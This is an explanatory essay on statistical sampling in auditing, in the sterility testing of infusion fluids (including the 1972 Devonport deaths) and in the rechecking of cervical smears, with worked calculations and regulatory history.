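Lewis Carman published the first probability model for audit tests in 1933, according to the *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*. The American profession did not seriously investigate the idea until after the Second World War. *Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession* (Tucker and Lordi, 1997) gives several reasons for the interest: accountants were unhappy with their traditional samples, industry was benefiting from statistical sampling, and large corporations had started to use it in their own accounts. Some accountants also doubted that a traditional sample would hold up if a statistician challenged it in court. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) obtained legal opinions, which did much to get the new methods accepted.

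Kenneth Stringer developed a sampling plan that the accounting firm Haskins & Sells adopted in 1962 (Tucker, 1994). In the 1970s other large firms invested in training and support. Felix, in *Sampling Risk vs. Nonsampling Risk in the Auditor's Logic Process*, reported that most of the larger American firms either made considerable use of statistical methods or were developing them. He also noted that auditors often failed to document how the results contributed to their overall conclusion.

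Statistical sampling then declined sharply in the 1980s. Gould (2021) reports two explanations in *Statistical Applications in Accounting*. One is that some large firms cut back their tests of individual transactions because they thought such tests revealed little about whether a routine system was working. The other is the AICPA's 1981 standard, SAS 39, which made nonstatistical samples as acceptable as statistical ones. The AICPA followed it with *Audit Sampling* (1982), a draft guide for all accountants who do audits. Auditors could now use their judgment to choose items and evaluate the results and still comply, and many did so because it was easier. Two decades later, Hall (2002) found in *Sampling practices of auditors in public accounting, industry, and government* that auditors in all three fields used nonstatistical methods for most of their samples.

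Some practitioners objected that statistics replaced their judgement with mechanical procedures. They had a point, since an auditor needs judgement to recognise a dubious customer. But judgement does not make up for a small sample. In 1982 Duke, Neter and Leitch tried eight statistical tests on four sets of accounts and found that decisions based on 100 items tended to carry a high risk of error. An auditor who uses judgement to pick 100 items runs a similar risk and cannot calculate it.

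### The two risks, and what the standards require

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of listed companies in the United States, sets its rules for sampling in *AS 2315*. The board inherited the text from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and the standard still carries an effective date of June 1983.

Sampling risk is the possibility that an auditor who tests a sample will reach a different conclusion than if she had tested every item in the same way. She may accept a balance that is materially wrong, which telephone engineers called the consumer's risk, or reject one that is sound, which they called the producer's risk.

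Non-sampling risk is the risk that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to sampling. The auditor may fail to recognise an error, or may choose a test that could not have revealed it. The PCAOB holds that planning, supervision and a well-run firm can make this risk negligible. That seems optimistic, because trained weapons inspectors missed 15% of defective parts, and those defects, unlike some accounting fraud, had not been deliberately disguised.

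Most other countries use International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530 or a version of it. The British version appears in *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), a comparison of seven large firms' methods by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator. Under the standard, a sample should give the auditor reasonable grounds for judging all the items, including those she did not test. Every item must have a chance of selection. A sample counts as statistical only if the auditor picks it at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the result.

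Under ISA 530, the auditor designs a sample to suit the purpose of the test and makes it large enough to reduce sampling risk to an acceptably low level. She then tests each item. If a document is missing and she has no other way to check the item, she must count it as an error. She investigates the nature and cause of any errors, projects monetary errors to the whole population, and decides whether the sample supports a conclusion. She may set an error aside as a one-off only in extremely rare cases, when she is highly certain that it is one. ISA 530 does not require a particular sample size or statistical model, so each firm has to work these out for itself.

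### Monetary unit sampling

Most of the large audit firms that sample statistically use monetary unit sampling, which selects individual pounds or dollars instead of invoices. The method descends from Stringer's plan.

Suppose that a company's customers owe it £10 million according to its books. The auditor can tolerate a misstatement of up to £500,000, wants 95% confidence and expects to find no errors. The number of picks is

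n = 3 × 10 / 0.5 = 60

The 3 comes from the rule of three. If £500,000 of the debts, or 5% of the pounds in the ledger, were fictitious, a random sample of 60 pounds would have a 95% chance of including at least one fictitious pound.

To select the sample, the auditor lists the invoices and keeps a running total of their values. She divides £10 million by 60 to get an interval of £166,667, chooses a random starting point within the first interval and then takes every 166,667th pound. She examines the whole invoice that contains each selected pound. An invoice's chance of selection is its recorded value divided by the interval.

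| Recorded value of the invoice | Chance of selection |
|---|---|
| £1,000 | 0.6% |
| £10,000 | 6% |
| £50,000 | 30% |
| £100,000 | 60% |
| £166,667 or more | 100% |

Large items are therefore certain to be in the sample. This matters because a single large item could hold a large error, and a simple random sample of 60 invoices from a ledger of 10,000 would probably miss the largest one. Under AS 2315, auditors should in any case individually examine every item for which they are unwilling to accept sampling risk.

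Now suppose that one of the picks falls on an invoice recorded at £1,000, and the auditor finds that the customer owes only £600. The invoice is overstated by 40%. She applies that percentage to the whole interval:

0.40 × £166,667 = £66,667

A £400 mistake justifies this response because a £1,000 invoice had only one chance in 167 of being selected. The one she found therefore stands for about 167 like it, and 167 errors of £400 come to roughly £66,700. If the same percentage error had turned up in an invoice larger than the interval, she would count only the actual amount, because that invoice was certain to be selected and so doesn't stand for any others.

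The £66,667 is a best estimate, and the auditor also needs an upper bound. With no errors in the sample, the bound would be three intervals, or £500,000. At 95% confidence the multiplier rises from 3 to about 4.75 when a sample contains one error, so Stringer's method adds 1.75 times the projected error:

£500,000 + 1.75 × £66,667 = about £617,000

This is more than she can tolerate. A single £400 mistake made the test fail because she had planned the smallest sample that would be enough if it contained no mistakes. She can test more invoices, look for other evidence or ask the company to investigate and correct its ledger. Stringer's bound is cautious, and statisticians have since proposed several tighter ones.

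### Understated and unrecorded items

The method is much worse at detecting understated amounts, because the lower the recorded amount, the less likely the auditor is to select it. If a clerk records a £100,000 invoice at £1,000, its chance of selection falls from 60% to 0.6%. This matters more for the company's debts, which a dishonest manager would rather understate, than for money owed to the company, which he usually wants to exaggerate.

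A sample drawn from the ledger cannot include a debt that nobody recorded, however large the sample, and checking every entry would miss it too. The PCAOB tells auditors to start from a different set of records that would include the missing items. For instance, to find unpaid bills that the company left out of its year-end accounts, an auditor can sample the payments it made in the following weeks. To find unrecorded sales, she can start from shipping documents and look for the matching entries.

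### McKesson & Robbins and the forged paper trail

In December 1938 the American drug company McKesson & Robbins went into receivership, and investigators found that about $19 million of its $87 million in reported assets did not exist. Its president, known as F. Donald Coster, was a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. He and three brothers, all using false names, had invented a trade in crude drugs. Canadian suppliers supposedly stored the goods in their own warehouses and shipped them straight to foreign customers. The brothers produced purchase orders, invoices, shipping notices and statements of stock, and made sure they agreed with one another. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, compared the papers for years and found them in order.

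A bigger sample would not have exposed the fraud, because the risk of missing it was almost entirely non-sampling risk. Nearly 22% of the recorded assets were fictitious, so a random sample of 60 dollars would have included about 13 fictitious ones, and the chance of including none was less than one in a million. But each invoice matched an order and each order matched a shipping notice, so the auditor would have passed every item.

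In 1939 the American accountants' institute began requiring auditors to be present when a company counted its stock and to write to customers to confirm what they owed, where this was practicable and the amounts mattered. Many auditors had done neither, and the English judges of 1896 had excused auditors who took a manager's word for the stock. Auditors could still count a sample of the stock or write to a sample of customers, but the evidence for each sampled item now came from outside the company's files.

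Confirmation can also fail if a customer who is part of the scheme confirms a debt that does not exist. Auditors must keep control of the letters and replies, because a manager who intercepts them can write the answers himself. A revised American standard, for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, extends the duty to cash that a bank or another outsider holds for the company. The auditor must confirm the cash or obtain evidence directly from whoever holds it.

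### Why large firms choose different sample sizes

For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015), Christensen, Elder and Glover put open-ended questions to the sampling experts of the Big Four accounting firms and two other international firms. Three of the six firms use statistical methods to test whether a control is working, and four favour them for testing amounts.

Nonstatistical methods are meant to give sample sizes similar to those from statistical methods. The FRC entered one set of facts into the calculators of its seven firms: a balance of £31.5 million, a tolerable error of £1.2 million, a significant risk and no evidence from other work. The calculators gave sample sizes between 71 and 79 items. The formula for monetary unit sampling, a statistical method, gives 79.

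In practice, the firms use different inputs, and the most influential is how much confidence the sample has to supply. The experts who spoke to Christensen and colleagues described ranges that all reach about 95% but start at anywhere from 30% to 63%. The low figures are for accounts that the auditor considers low-risk and has already tested in other ways. The choice of confidence level makes a large difference for the £10 million ledger with the same tolerable misstatement of £500,000.

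| Confidence required from the sample | Approximate number of picks |
|---|---|
| 95% | 60 |
| 90% | 46 |
| 70% | 24 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 30% | 7 |

Firms also differ in how much error they expect. Two of the six often plan for no error, while another plans for a fifth of the tolerable amount, which would raise the sample from 60 items to roughly 90. Most samples used to test amounts contain between 10 and 100 items.

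Samples for testing controls are usually smaller. An auditor who can tolerate a 10% failure rate and wants 90% confidence needs to test 22 items and find no failures. If she can tolerate only 5% and wants 95% confidence, she needs 59. The FRC found that firms tested between 10 and 60 items for controls that operate several times a day, although they seldom used either extreme. An auditor who tests ten items and finds no failures can be 90% confident only that the control fails no more than about one time in five.

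If the auditor finds a failure, two of the six firms let her double the sample and accept the control if she finds no more. Dodge and Romig offered a similar second sample for doubtful batches, but their tables accounted for it in advance. With 22 items, a control that really fails 10% of the time has a 9.8% chance of passing at first and another 2.4% chance of passing after the sample is doubled. The added risk is small, but it takes the total above the 10% that the auditor planned for. An expert at another firm told Christensen and colleagues that his teams usually don't extend the sample, because they would probably find more failures.

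All six firms generally require auditors to project the errors they find, but their rules on exceptions differ. One firm forbids auditors to treat an error as an anomaly, while another lets them do so without consulting anyone outside the team. In the earlier example, an auditor who called the £400 mistake an anomaly would report £400 instead of £66,667. One expert said that teams sometimes do not project a small error because they do not realise how large the projection could be.

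Many auditors still choose items haphazardly, using neither a system nor a random number generator. Standards allow this for nonstatistical samples. Some firms require a larger sample to compensate, and AICPA guidance suggests adding 10% to 50%. The extra items reduce sampling risk but not bias, because an auditor who unconsciously avoids thick files will avoid them as much in a sample of 90 as in a sample of 60.

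### Overrated evidence and pressure on fees

The more confidence an auditor believes she already has from other evidence, the less she needs from the sample. In most firms she selects that level of confidence from a drop-down menu, and a calculator reduces the sample size accordingly. When the FRC looked at audit files, it found that teams rarely explained these choices. In most of the problem cases, teams had claimed too much confidence from other evidence and so tested too few items to support a conclusion. In two cases they had tested more than they needed. Some firms also struggled at first to explain how their own tables followed from the underlying statistical models.

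The way some firms combine evidence may itself overstate their confidence. In an FRC example, an auditor who needs 90% confidence takes 60% from her tests of controls and the other 30% from a sample. Adding percentages like this is hard to justify. If the controls leave a 40% chance that a material error survives, and the sample has a 70% chance of missing it, both fail 28% of the time and the combined confidence is 72%. To reach 90%, the sample would have to supply 75%, which for the £10 million ledger means 28 picks instead of 7.

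The appendix to AS 2315 multiplies the risks in this way, although the PCAOB warns that its model is a planning aid and leaves out some factors. Multiplying them also assumes that the two kinds of evidence fail independently. A manager who can override controls can often forge documents as well, and then even 72% is too high.

It is harder to establish whether low fees shrink samples. Matthews attributes the growing use of risk assessment since the 1980s to commercial pressure on auditors, and risk assessment lets a firm justify a sample of 7 instead of 60. However, Matthews is explaining a long trend and does not estimate how many items a cut in fees removes. The FRC found that auditors mostly erred towards small samples, as one would expect if they were short of time. But its reviewers looked at only a few files, and auditors might instead overrate their other evidence because it is difficult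 to judge.

Regulators can push firms to test more. After American inspectors began to concentrate on how auditors test revenue, one firm set a minimum of 25 items for the audits they inspect, and another began strongly encouraging its auditors to test individual sales. Yet each of the six firms surveyed uses the same policies for testing amounts at listed and private companies, even though a failed audit of a listed company can hurt many more investors.

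### Software that tests every transaction

An auditor with a copy of the client's ledger no longer has to choose between 60 invoices and all of them. Software can add up every column, recalculate the tax on every sale, list duplicate payments and match each invoice to an order and a delivery record. Some frauds would not survive this. In the 1930s a bookkeeper at an American car-finance company hid her thefts by entering the stolen amount into an adding machine before she printed the list of customers' debts. The printed debts were genuine but the total was too high. A sample of the debts would have revealed nothing, while a program that added them up again would have found the difference at once. (Her employer's accountants had accepted the totals, and a jury cleared them because they had agreed only to a limited review.)

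Software of this kind compares records with other records, so it cannot show whether the goods exist, whether the customer will pay or whether a contract has a side letter that nobody entered. If someone had typed the McKesson papers into a database, every fictitious sale would have matched its order and its shipping notice. The software also cannot find a bill that is missing from all the files it receives. It removes sampling risk from the tests it performs but leaves most of the non-sampling risk.

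The FRC found that audit firms credit data analytics with only 20% to 60% confidence, although such tools may cover an entire ledger. Some firms had begun to replace samples with analytics, most often for revenue, and one imagined sampling becoming a "last resort". Others still depended mainly on samples, partly because many clients could not supply good enough data. Even the firms keenest on analytics expected to keep sampling to check whether the client's reports were reliable enough to put into the software.

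An older objection is that the public would misunderstand what full testing means. In 1998 the *Journal of Accountancy* ran an article praising software that tests all of a client's data. In a letter of protest, *100% testing vs. sampling*, the Los Angeles accountant Chazen (1998) feared that it would raise expectations of auditors "to a level that I think is unacceptable". The standard audit report of the time told readers that auditors examined evidence "on a test basis", and he did not want magazine articles to change that before the standard setters did. He was plainly protecting his profession from a heavier duty, and a client could fairly reply that if a cheap test finds errors, the auditor should run it. But he was right that people would misread the claim, since an investor who hears that the auditor tested every transaction may well conclude that every transaction was genuine.

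Full testing also leaves people with new entries to review. If a program checks two million entries and flags 0.5% as unusual, the auditor has 10,000 to explain. She will probably narrow the criteria or look at only some of the flagged entries, so a person again examines only a small, targeted sample.

American rules that apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 address part of this. An auditor who uses software to single out items must investigate whether they point to misstatements or weak controls. Musica's forgeries purported to come from outsiders, and the rules also require the auditor to consider whether the company could have altered electronic information it received from outsiders, such as a bank's payment file, before handing it over.

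Regulators have reported less on whether the tools improve audits. In June 2025 the British regulator published a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI. It found that the firms did not formally monitor how these tools affected audit quality. In the United States, an amended AS 2315 paragraph on non-sampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026, as part of new rules on firms' quality control.

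## The 1972 Devonport infusions: a contaminated batch that passed its test

In 1972 five patients died at the Devonport section of Plymouth General Hospital, in south-west England, after receiving intravenous fluid from a batch that had passed its test. Manufacturers tested only a few bottles from each batch and sold the rest unopened, because a bottle opened to check for bacteria could no longer be given to a patient.

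### Five deaths in three days

The fluid was 5% dextrose, a sugar solution that hospitals drip into patients who cannot eat. Evans Medical made it at Speke in Liverpool and issued the batch in April 1971. According to Hansard (1972), the official record of Parliament, the first two patients died on 29 February 1972 and the last on 2 March. By 4 March the hospital's doctors had established that all five patients had received dextrose from the same sub-batch.

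Junior staff had become suspicious first, probably in part because the deaths came so close together. A single death among seriously ill patients would have stood out much less. Even after the doctors' warning, a hospital spokesman told reporters that nothing ruled out other causes of death, according to a news report in the archive Papers Past.

Meers, Calder and colleagues (1973) concluded in *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution. The Devonport Incident*, published in *The Lancet*, that at least four of the patients had died of acute endotoxic shock, a collapse caused by poisons in the walls of certain bacteria. They also grew three of the organisms found in the bottles, using dextrose solution at room temperature. The bacteria reached about 10 million per millilitre in three weeks, then slowly declined to between 10,000 and 100,000 after 11 months, about the same as in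 contaminated bottles of that age. A few bacteria that survived sterilisation could therefore multiply enough during storage to make a bottle deadly.

### Where the bad bottles stood

Evans sterilised its bottles in an autoclave, a pressure vessel that heats its contents with steam. The Science Museum's *Remembering the Devonport Incident 50 years on* describes two bottles from the batch, one safe and one deadly. A fault in the autoclave meant only the top two shelves got hot enough, so bacteria survived in bottles on the lower shelf. The company's testers sampled only the top shelf, found those bottles clean and passed the whole batch.

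Patel and Chotai (2011), in *Documentation and Records*, attribute the fault to poor maintenance, poor understanding of the autoclave and a change in its operation that workers passed on by word of mouth. Operators regularly departed from the written instructions, often to compensate for malfunctioning equipment. The official inquiry, chaired by the barrister Cecil Clothier, published its *Report of the Committee appointed to inquire into the circumstances* in July 1972. The committee blamed "human failings at Evans Medical, ranging from simple carelessness to poor management".

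Evans had sent out 666 bottles of the sub-batch, and health officials recovered 155. About a third of these were contaminated, roughly what one would expect if one shelf in three had stayed too cool. The figure is approximate because, according to Hansard, a laboratory judged the other two-thirds clean mainly by eye and cultured only a small sample of them.

The test failed because the contamination was clustered on the lower shelf and the sample was not random, since bottles on that shelf had no chance of selection. Evans could have tested every bottle on the top shelf without finding anything wrong. If the same number of bad bottles had been scattered over all three shelves, ten bottles from the top would have had about a 98% chance of including one. Ten bottles chosen at random from the whole autoclave would have had the same chance, even with the contamination clustered.

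A tester who knew that heat could vary by shelf would have needed to test even fewer bottles. If every bottle on the lower shelf was contaminated, a sample of one bottle from each shelf was certain to include a bad one, while a sample of three bottles chosen at random had only a 70% chance of including one.

In Parliament, the Plymouth MP David Owen worried about the 511 bottles that nobody had traced. He said that if a third of them were also contaminated, hospitals might have used about 170 bad bottles without anyone knowing. According to Hansard, Joseph, the minister responsible for health, replied that the other bottles had probably done no harm. The evidence was too weak to settle this, because the recovered bottles were the ones hospitals had not yet used, not a random sample of the 666. The lack of other reported deaths was not very reassuring either, since doctors could easily have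 attributed an isolated death to the patient's illness.

### How little a sterility test can find

A random test would probably have exposed the Devonport batch because so much of it was contaminated. Contamination is much harder to find when it affects a smaller share of a batch. The pharmacopoeias, the official books of standards for medicines, do not require testing more than 20 containers, even from a very large batch. The detection formula gives the following chances that a random sample of 20 includes a contaminated container.

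| Share of units contaminated | Chance that 20 units include one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | more than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002% |

Testing more bottles helps little. In a batch of 7,000 bottles with seven bad ones, a manufacturer would have to open about 2,400 for a 95% chance of including at least one bad bottle.

These figures also assume that the technician always recognises a contaminated bottle. At the time, technicians usually took a small amount of fluid from each bottle and tried to grow bacteria from it. If a 500-millilitre bottle contains ten live bacteria and the technician draws 10 millilitres, the chance of drawing at least one bacterium is only 18%. If a third of a batch were contaminated at this level, a random test of ten bottles would detect the problem 47% of the time instead of 98%. Waiting a few weeks before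 testing would help a great deal, because the bacteria would multiply in the meantime.

In a second incident, on 24 April 1972, a patient at Kettering General Hospital reacted badly to dextrose from another manufacturer, Travenol Laboratories, but survived. Travenol's routine test had found bacteria in samples from the batch of 7,000 bottles. Following its normal procedure, the company tested other samples, found nothing and released the batch, according to Hansard.

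A second test can be justified because a technician can contaminate a clean sample while opening it. But if a batch passes whenever either test is clean, the procedure protects patients much less. If 1% of bottles are contaminated and each test samples 20, the chance of rejecting the batch falls from 18% to about 3%.

After the patient's reaction, the Public Health Laboratory Service found organisms in two of 48 bottles from the Travenol batch, while the company tested more than 500 and found none (Hansard gives both results). If the two contaminated bottles had been randomly distributed among all those tested, the chance of both being among the 48 would have been less than 1%. The contamination may have been clustered or happened after the bottles left the factory, or one laboratory's methods may have been at fault. Inspectors could not establish the source.

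### Testing the steriliser instead of the bottles

Joseph told Parliament that the main safeguards were a sound sterilising procedure, good records and frequent examination of the whole process. By the time the Clothier report came out in July, officers from his department had visited a random sample of hospitals and found that some had to improve their sterilising facilities. The department had also asked every National Health Service hospital that made its own infusion fluids to examine its methods.

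Manufacturers must now validate a steriliser before they rely on it. They place sensors throughout a load, find the places that heat most slowly and show that even these stay hot enough for long enough, with a margin of safety. They document the results and keep records showing that each later load met the same conditions. Patel and Chotai suggest that the modern demand for documented evidence may go back to Devonport.

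These records can support a much stronger conclusion than a sample of bottles because heat kills bacteria at a predictable rate. Suppose that a bottle contains 100 heat-resistant spores, the dormant form in which some bacteria survive harsh conditions, and that each minute and a half at 121 °C kills 90% of those still alive. Twelve minutes contain eight such intervals, so the expected number of survivors is

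100 × 0.1^8 = 0.000001

or about one contaminated bottle in a million. Manufacturers commonly aim for this level when they sterilise a product in its sealed container. To support the same claim by sampling, the rule of three would require about 3 million bottles without a single bad one.

A cool shelf is dangerous because spores die more slowly at lower temperatures. A common rule of thumb is that they die ten times more slowly when the temperature is 10 °C lower. By the same calculation, about 16 of the 100 spores in each bottle on a shelf 10 °C cooler would survive the same twelve minutes.

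Hospitals also developed better ways to use test bottles. *An 'in-production' method for testing the sterility of infusion fluids* (Rycroft and Moon, 1975) describes a scheme at Southend General Hospital. Pharmacy staff added powdered broth to some bottles before sterilising them, then kept them warm for a week to see whether anything grew. Because the whole bottle became a culture, detection no longer depended on whether a small sample of the fluid contained bacteria. Staff also rotated the test bottles through different positions in the autoclave, so a lasting cold spot would eventually affect one of them, although a fault in a single load could still go undetected.

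In 18 months the staff sent only one suspicious bottle to the laboratory, and it was sterile. Rycroft and Moon acknowledged that any test of a small share of a batch has a "large sampling error". Bacteria also grew poorly or not at all in five of the fluids they tried, so staff would have to dilute most of these before testing and could not test one of them this way.

In *Use of spore strips for monitoring the sterilization of bottled fluids*, Selkon, Sisson and Ingham looked for spores heat-resistant enough to test the standard cycle for bottled fluids, 30 minutes at 115 °C. If such spores cannot grow after a cycle, the place where they stood probably became hot enough. Finding no bacteria in an ordinary bottle is weaker evidence of this, because the bottle may have contained very few to begin with.

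Some signs of heating are easy enough to check on every item. At Southend, staff fixed autoclave tape to each crate. The Devonport bottles had a similar sign by accident, because sufficient heat dulled their aluminium caps. The cap on the contaminated bottle in the Science Museum is still shiny. Someone who knew this might have separated the good bottles from the bad without opening any.

According to the US Pharmacopeia's *71 Sterility Tests*, a sterility test is not designed to ensure by itself that a batch is sterile. Manufacturers have to ensure sterility mainly by validating the process. The test is still a common requirement. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's medicines regulator, accepts the British, European and American versions, whose methods have matched since editions of around 2004.

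For some products, however, regulators let a manufacturer skip the test and release a batch based on its sterilising records, a practice called parametric release. It suits products that the manufacturer heats in their sealed containers, but not medicines that heat would damage. Workers must assemble those from sterile ingredients in a clean room, so there is no final heating step to measure.

American officials were also focusing on manufacturing. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted recalls of 608 infusion and similar products between July 1965 and November 1975, covering more than 43 million containers. Most of the recalls were for contamination, usually caused by manufacturing problems. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was drafting stricter controls.

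Britain had no reported sterilising disaster on the scale of Devonport between 1972 and 2001, according to NHS Scotland's guide to managing sterilisers, *SHTM 2010 Part 1* (2001). This is encouraging, but such disasters were rare before 1972 too, and hospitals and manufacturers had since changed much else.

### What sterilising records miss

A thermometer that reads 10 °C too high will make a failed cycle look successful in the record. An accurate thermometer on the top shelf can also miss a cold lower shelf, as Evans's test bottles did. Manufacturers can reduce these risks by calibrating their instruments, comparing independent sensors and measuring the temperature in the slowest-heating part of the load.

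Readings help only if someone checks them, and at Hawke's Bay Hospital in New Zealand nobody did. The printer that should have confirmed each cycle of one autoclave had been broken for months, so staff had to check a computer instead, Hawkes Bay Today reported. On 2 February 2019, a member of the nursing staff who was not trained in sterilisation unloaded the machine without checking. Newshub's *Review finds 'many errors' in Hawkes Bay Hospital sterilsation failure* (2019) adds that this person also overlooked an indicator that changes colour after sterilisation, and that the staff who unpacked the equipment for surgery did not check it either. Nobody noticed the mistake until 11 February. The hospital had several safeguards for every load, but each person may have assumed that someone else had already checked.

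A dishonest operator can defeat the system more thoroughly. In *Medical devices sterilised by Steril Milano* (2021), the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, warned that fraud at an Italian sterilising contractor might have left devices from several manufacturers incompletely sterilised. A manufacturer that relies on a contractor's certificates is in much the same position as the auditors who trusted McKesson & Robbins's invoices.

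The heat calculation also depends on how many bacteria were in the bottle at the start. With a million equally resistant spores instead of 100, the same twelve minutes would leave about one bottle in 100 contaminated. *Infusion Product with TNTC Bioburden Released to the Market* (Chapman, 2024) reports that FDA inspectors found in 2022 that a company in Puerto Rico had released many batches of an infusion product despite bacterial counts too high to measure.

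Even a perfect cycle cannot protect a bottle that lets bacteria in afterwards. Evans had recalled 150,000 bottles in 1966, probably because of faulty seals. In 2010 three newborns died at Mainz University Hospital in Germany after receiving liquid nutrition that the hospital pharmacy had prepared that day. Investigators traced the bacteria to a hairline crack in a purchased bottle of amino acids, which had been contaminated weeks or months earlier, according to *Lesser-known or hidden reservoirs of infection and implications for adequate prevention strategies*. The pharmacy had followed its clean-room procedures meticulously. Its routine tests detected the bacteria the following night, and staff immediately stopped using the mixtures, but the babies had already received theirs.

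## Cervical smears: rechecking one in ten or glancing at all of them

A bottle of dextrose can't be given to a patient once it has been opened for testing, but a laboratory can reread a microscope slide as often as staff time allows. For cervical smears, American regulators required laboratories to give one slide in ten a thorough second reading, while British laboratories took a brief second look at every slide.

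### How a laboratory misses an abnormal smear

A doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix, and the laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, trained to recognise abnormal cells, then examines the slide field by field under a microscope. This normally takes six or seven minutes for a conventional smear (Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues, 2008, *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses*). A senior specialist checks anything abnormal she finds, but if she finds nothing abnormal, the laboratory usually reports the smear as negative without a second opinion.

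A laboratory false negative is a smear that a laboratory reports as normal even though it contains abnormal cells. *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a 1997 guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, lists several causes. The slide may hold only a few abnormal cells, blood or inflammation may hide them, or the reader's attention may lapse.

A false negative delays treatment, because early cervical cancer usually has no symptoms and the woman has no reason to see a doctor before her next test. Doctors can treat the early changes much more successfully than the cancer. The Los Angeles Times article *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* described a patient who died 15 months after her diagnosis.

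Regular testing gives some protection against missed lesions. If a laboratory misses 25% of abnormal smears, CDC calculates that it will miss the same lesion three years in a row only 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). But this assumes that the three misses are independent, and a lesion that sheds few cells is probably hard to spot every year. The calculation also doesn't apply to women who are rarely tested.

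### The American 10% rule

In the 1980s American newspapers reported that some laboratories were reading smears carelessly. A *Wall Street Journal* article described laboratory "sweatshops" that missed about one cancer in four, according to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists. In 1988 a Senate report warned that the lack of federal standards for reading smears "may endanger the health of American women" (Federal Register, 2009), and Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) that year. In 1989 California shut down a laboratory that processed almost 700,000 smears a year, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Citing Public Safety, State Shuts Down Pap Test Lab".

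Under the current federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a supervisor or experienced cytotechnologist must review at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists read as negative before the laboratory reports those results. Nobody may read more than 100 slides in 24 hours. When a patient has a high-grade lesion (an advanced precancerous change) or cancer, the laboratory must reread any negative smears it still has from her previous five years.

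The laboratory must choose the 10% sample at random from its whole caseload, but must include some cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) used almost the same wording in a proposed standard, under the heading "Targeted Re-examination". If a laboratory deliberately adds high-risk patients, it cannot estimate its total misses simply by multiplying the number found in the sample by ten.

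CDC accepts only a random recheck as a measure of the false-negative rate, which is

FN / (FN + TP)

where FN is the number of abnormal smears that the first reader missed and TP is the number she found. If she finds 20 abnormal smears among 1,000, and a full recheck of the other 980 turns up five more, her false-negative rate is 5/25, or 20%. CDC suggests investigating a laboratory with a higher rate than that and considers 5% about the lowest that people can achieve.

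### Why a 10% recheck finds few misses

Suppose a laboratory has 50,000 negative smears, of which 250 are false negatives. A random 10% recheck covers 5,000 slides and will include about 25 of the false negatives. If the reviewer spots 80% of these, she finds about 20, and the laboratory reports the other 230 as normal. Even if she caught all 25, it would still report about 225 as normal.

An error rate of one in 200 is realistic. In 1993 a Rhode Island hospital reread almost 30,000 smears after inspectors found serious faults in its laboratory. According to CDC, the original results were correct in 99.4% of cases. CDC cites this as evidence that rereading everything is rarely productive, but the other 0.6% comes to about 180 smears.

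The recheck is also a weak test of individual staff. Under CLIA, a laboratory must reassess each cytotechnologist's workload limit every six months, based partly on the 10% review of her slides. If she passes 5,000 slides as negative in that time, with the same error rate as in the illustration, the reviewer will find about two of her misses. If a colleague misses twice as many, the reviewer will find four on average, but there is nearly a one in four chance of finding two or fewer.

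Government inspectors check even fewer slides. In the surveys that CDC describes, they reread at least 0.1% of a laboratory's yearly volume, with a minimum of 100 slides. If one slide in 200 is a false negative, a sample of 100 has only a 39% chance of including one.

### A brief look at every slide

British laboratories used rapid review. Baker (1997), in *AN EVALUATION OF RAPID REVIEW AS A METHOD OF QUALITY-CONTROL*, describes it as a 30-second look at every negative smear and notes that British professional bodies had recently recommended it. Later guidance allowed 60 seconds. The reviewer scans the slide quickly at low magnification and sends it for a full reading if anything looks suspicious. Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, reports that by 1999 all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England used the method.

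A brief look misses more on each slide than a recheck does, but it does not have to be very good to find more false negatives overall than the 10% recheck. In the illustration, the recheck finds 20 of 250 false negatives, or 8%. A reviewer who glances at every slide will find more than that if she spots at least one in 12.

*Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing* (Schenck, 2000) pooled 14 studies of rapid review and compared them with older results from full rechecks of random samples. The pooled rates imply the following numbers of additional abnormal smears per 50,000 negative slides.

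| Type of abnormality | Brief look at all slides | Full recheck of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All abnormalities | 90 | 19 |
| Precancerous lesions of any grade | 35 | 6 |
| High-grade lesions | 10 | 1 |

The same figures allow a rough estimate of what the brief look misses. If fully rechecking a tenth of the slides finds 19 abnormal smears, fully rechecking every slide would find about 190, so the brief look catches a little under half. It catches nearly 80% of high-grade lesions, presumably because badly abnormal cells are easier to notice. However, the two methods were mostly tried in different laboratories, so some of the difference may come from the slides or the staff.

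Three Brazilian studies avoided this problem by trying both methods in the same laboratory. *Revisão rápida de esfregaços cervicais como método de garantia interna de qualidade* (Amaral, Santos and colleagues, 2003) covered 2,750 smears that staff had read as negative. One senior cytotechnologist looked at each for a minute, and another fully reread about a tenth. Two specialist doctors then read every slide independently, with a third to help settle disagreements, and this established that there were 84 misses to find. The first cytotechnologist found 62 of them, including all six high-grade lesions. The 10% sample contained 12 misses, and the second cytotechnologist found six.

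Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review*, had reviewers take the brief look before the routine reading instead of after it. They also tried fully rechecking negative smears from patients with clinical risk factors. In one year, across 6,135 smears, the brief look found 132 false negatives, the risk-based recheck found 32, and the random 10% recheck found seven.

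Utagawa and colleagues got a less favourable result for the brief look. It found 77 abnormal smears among 3,067 negatives, compared with 22 from a full recheck of 370. But it found only five high-grade lesions, while the recheck found four. At the recheck's rate, the 3,067 slides would have contained about 33. Four lesions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the gap is a reason to doubt that a brief look always catches the worst cases.

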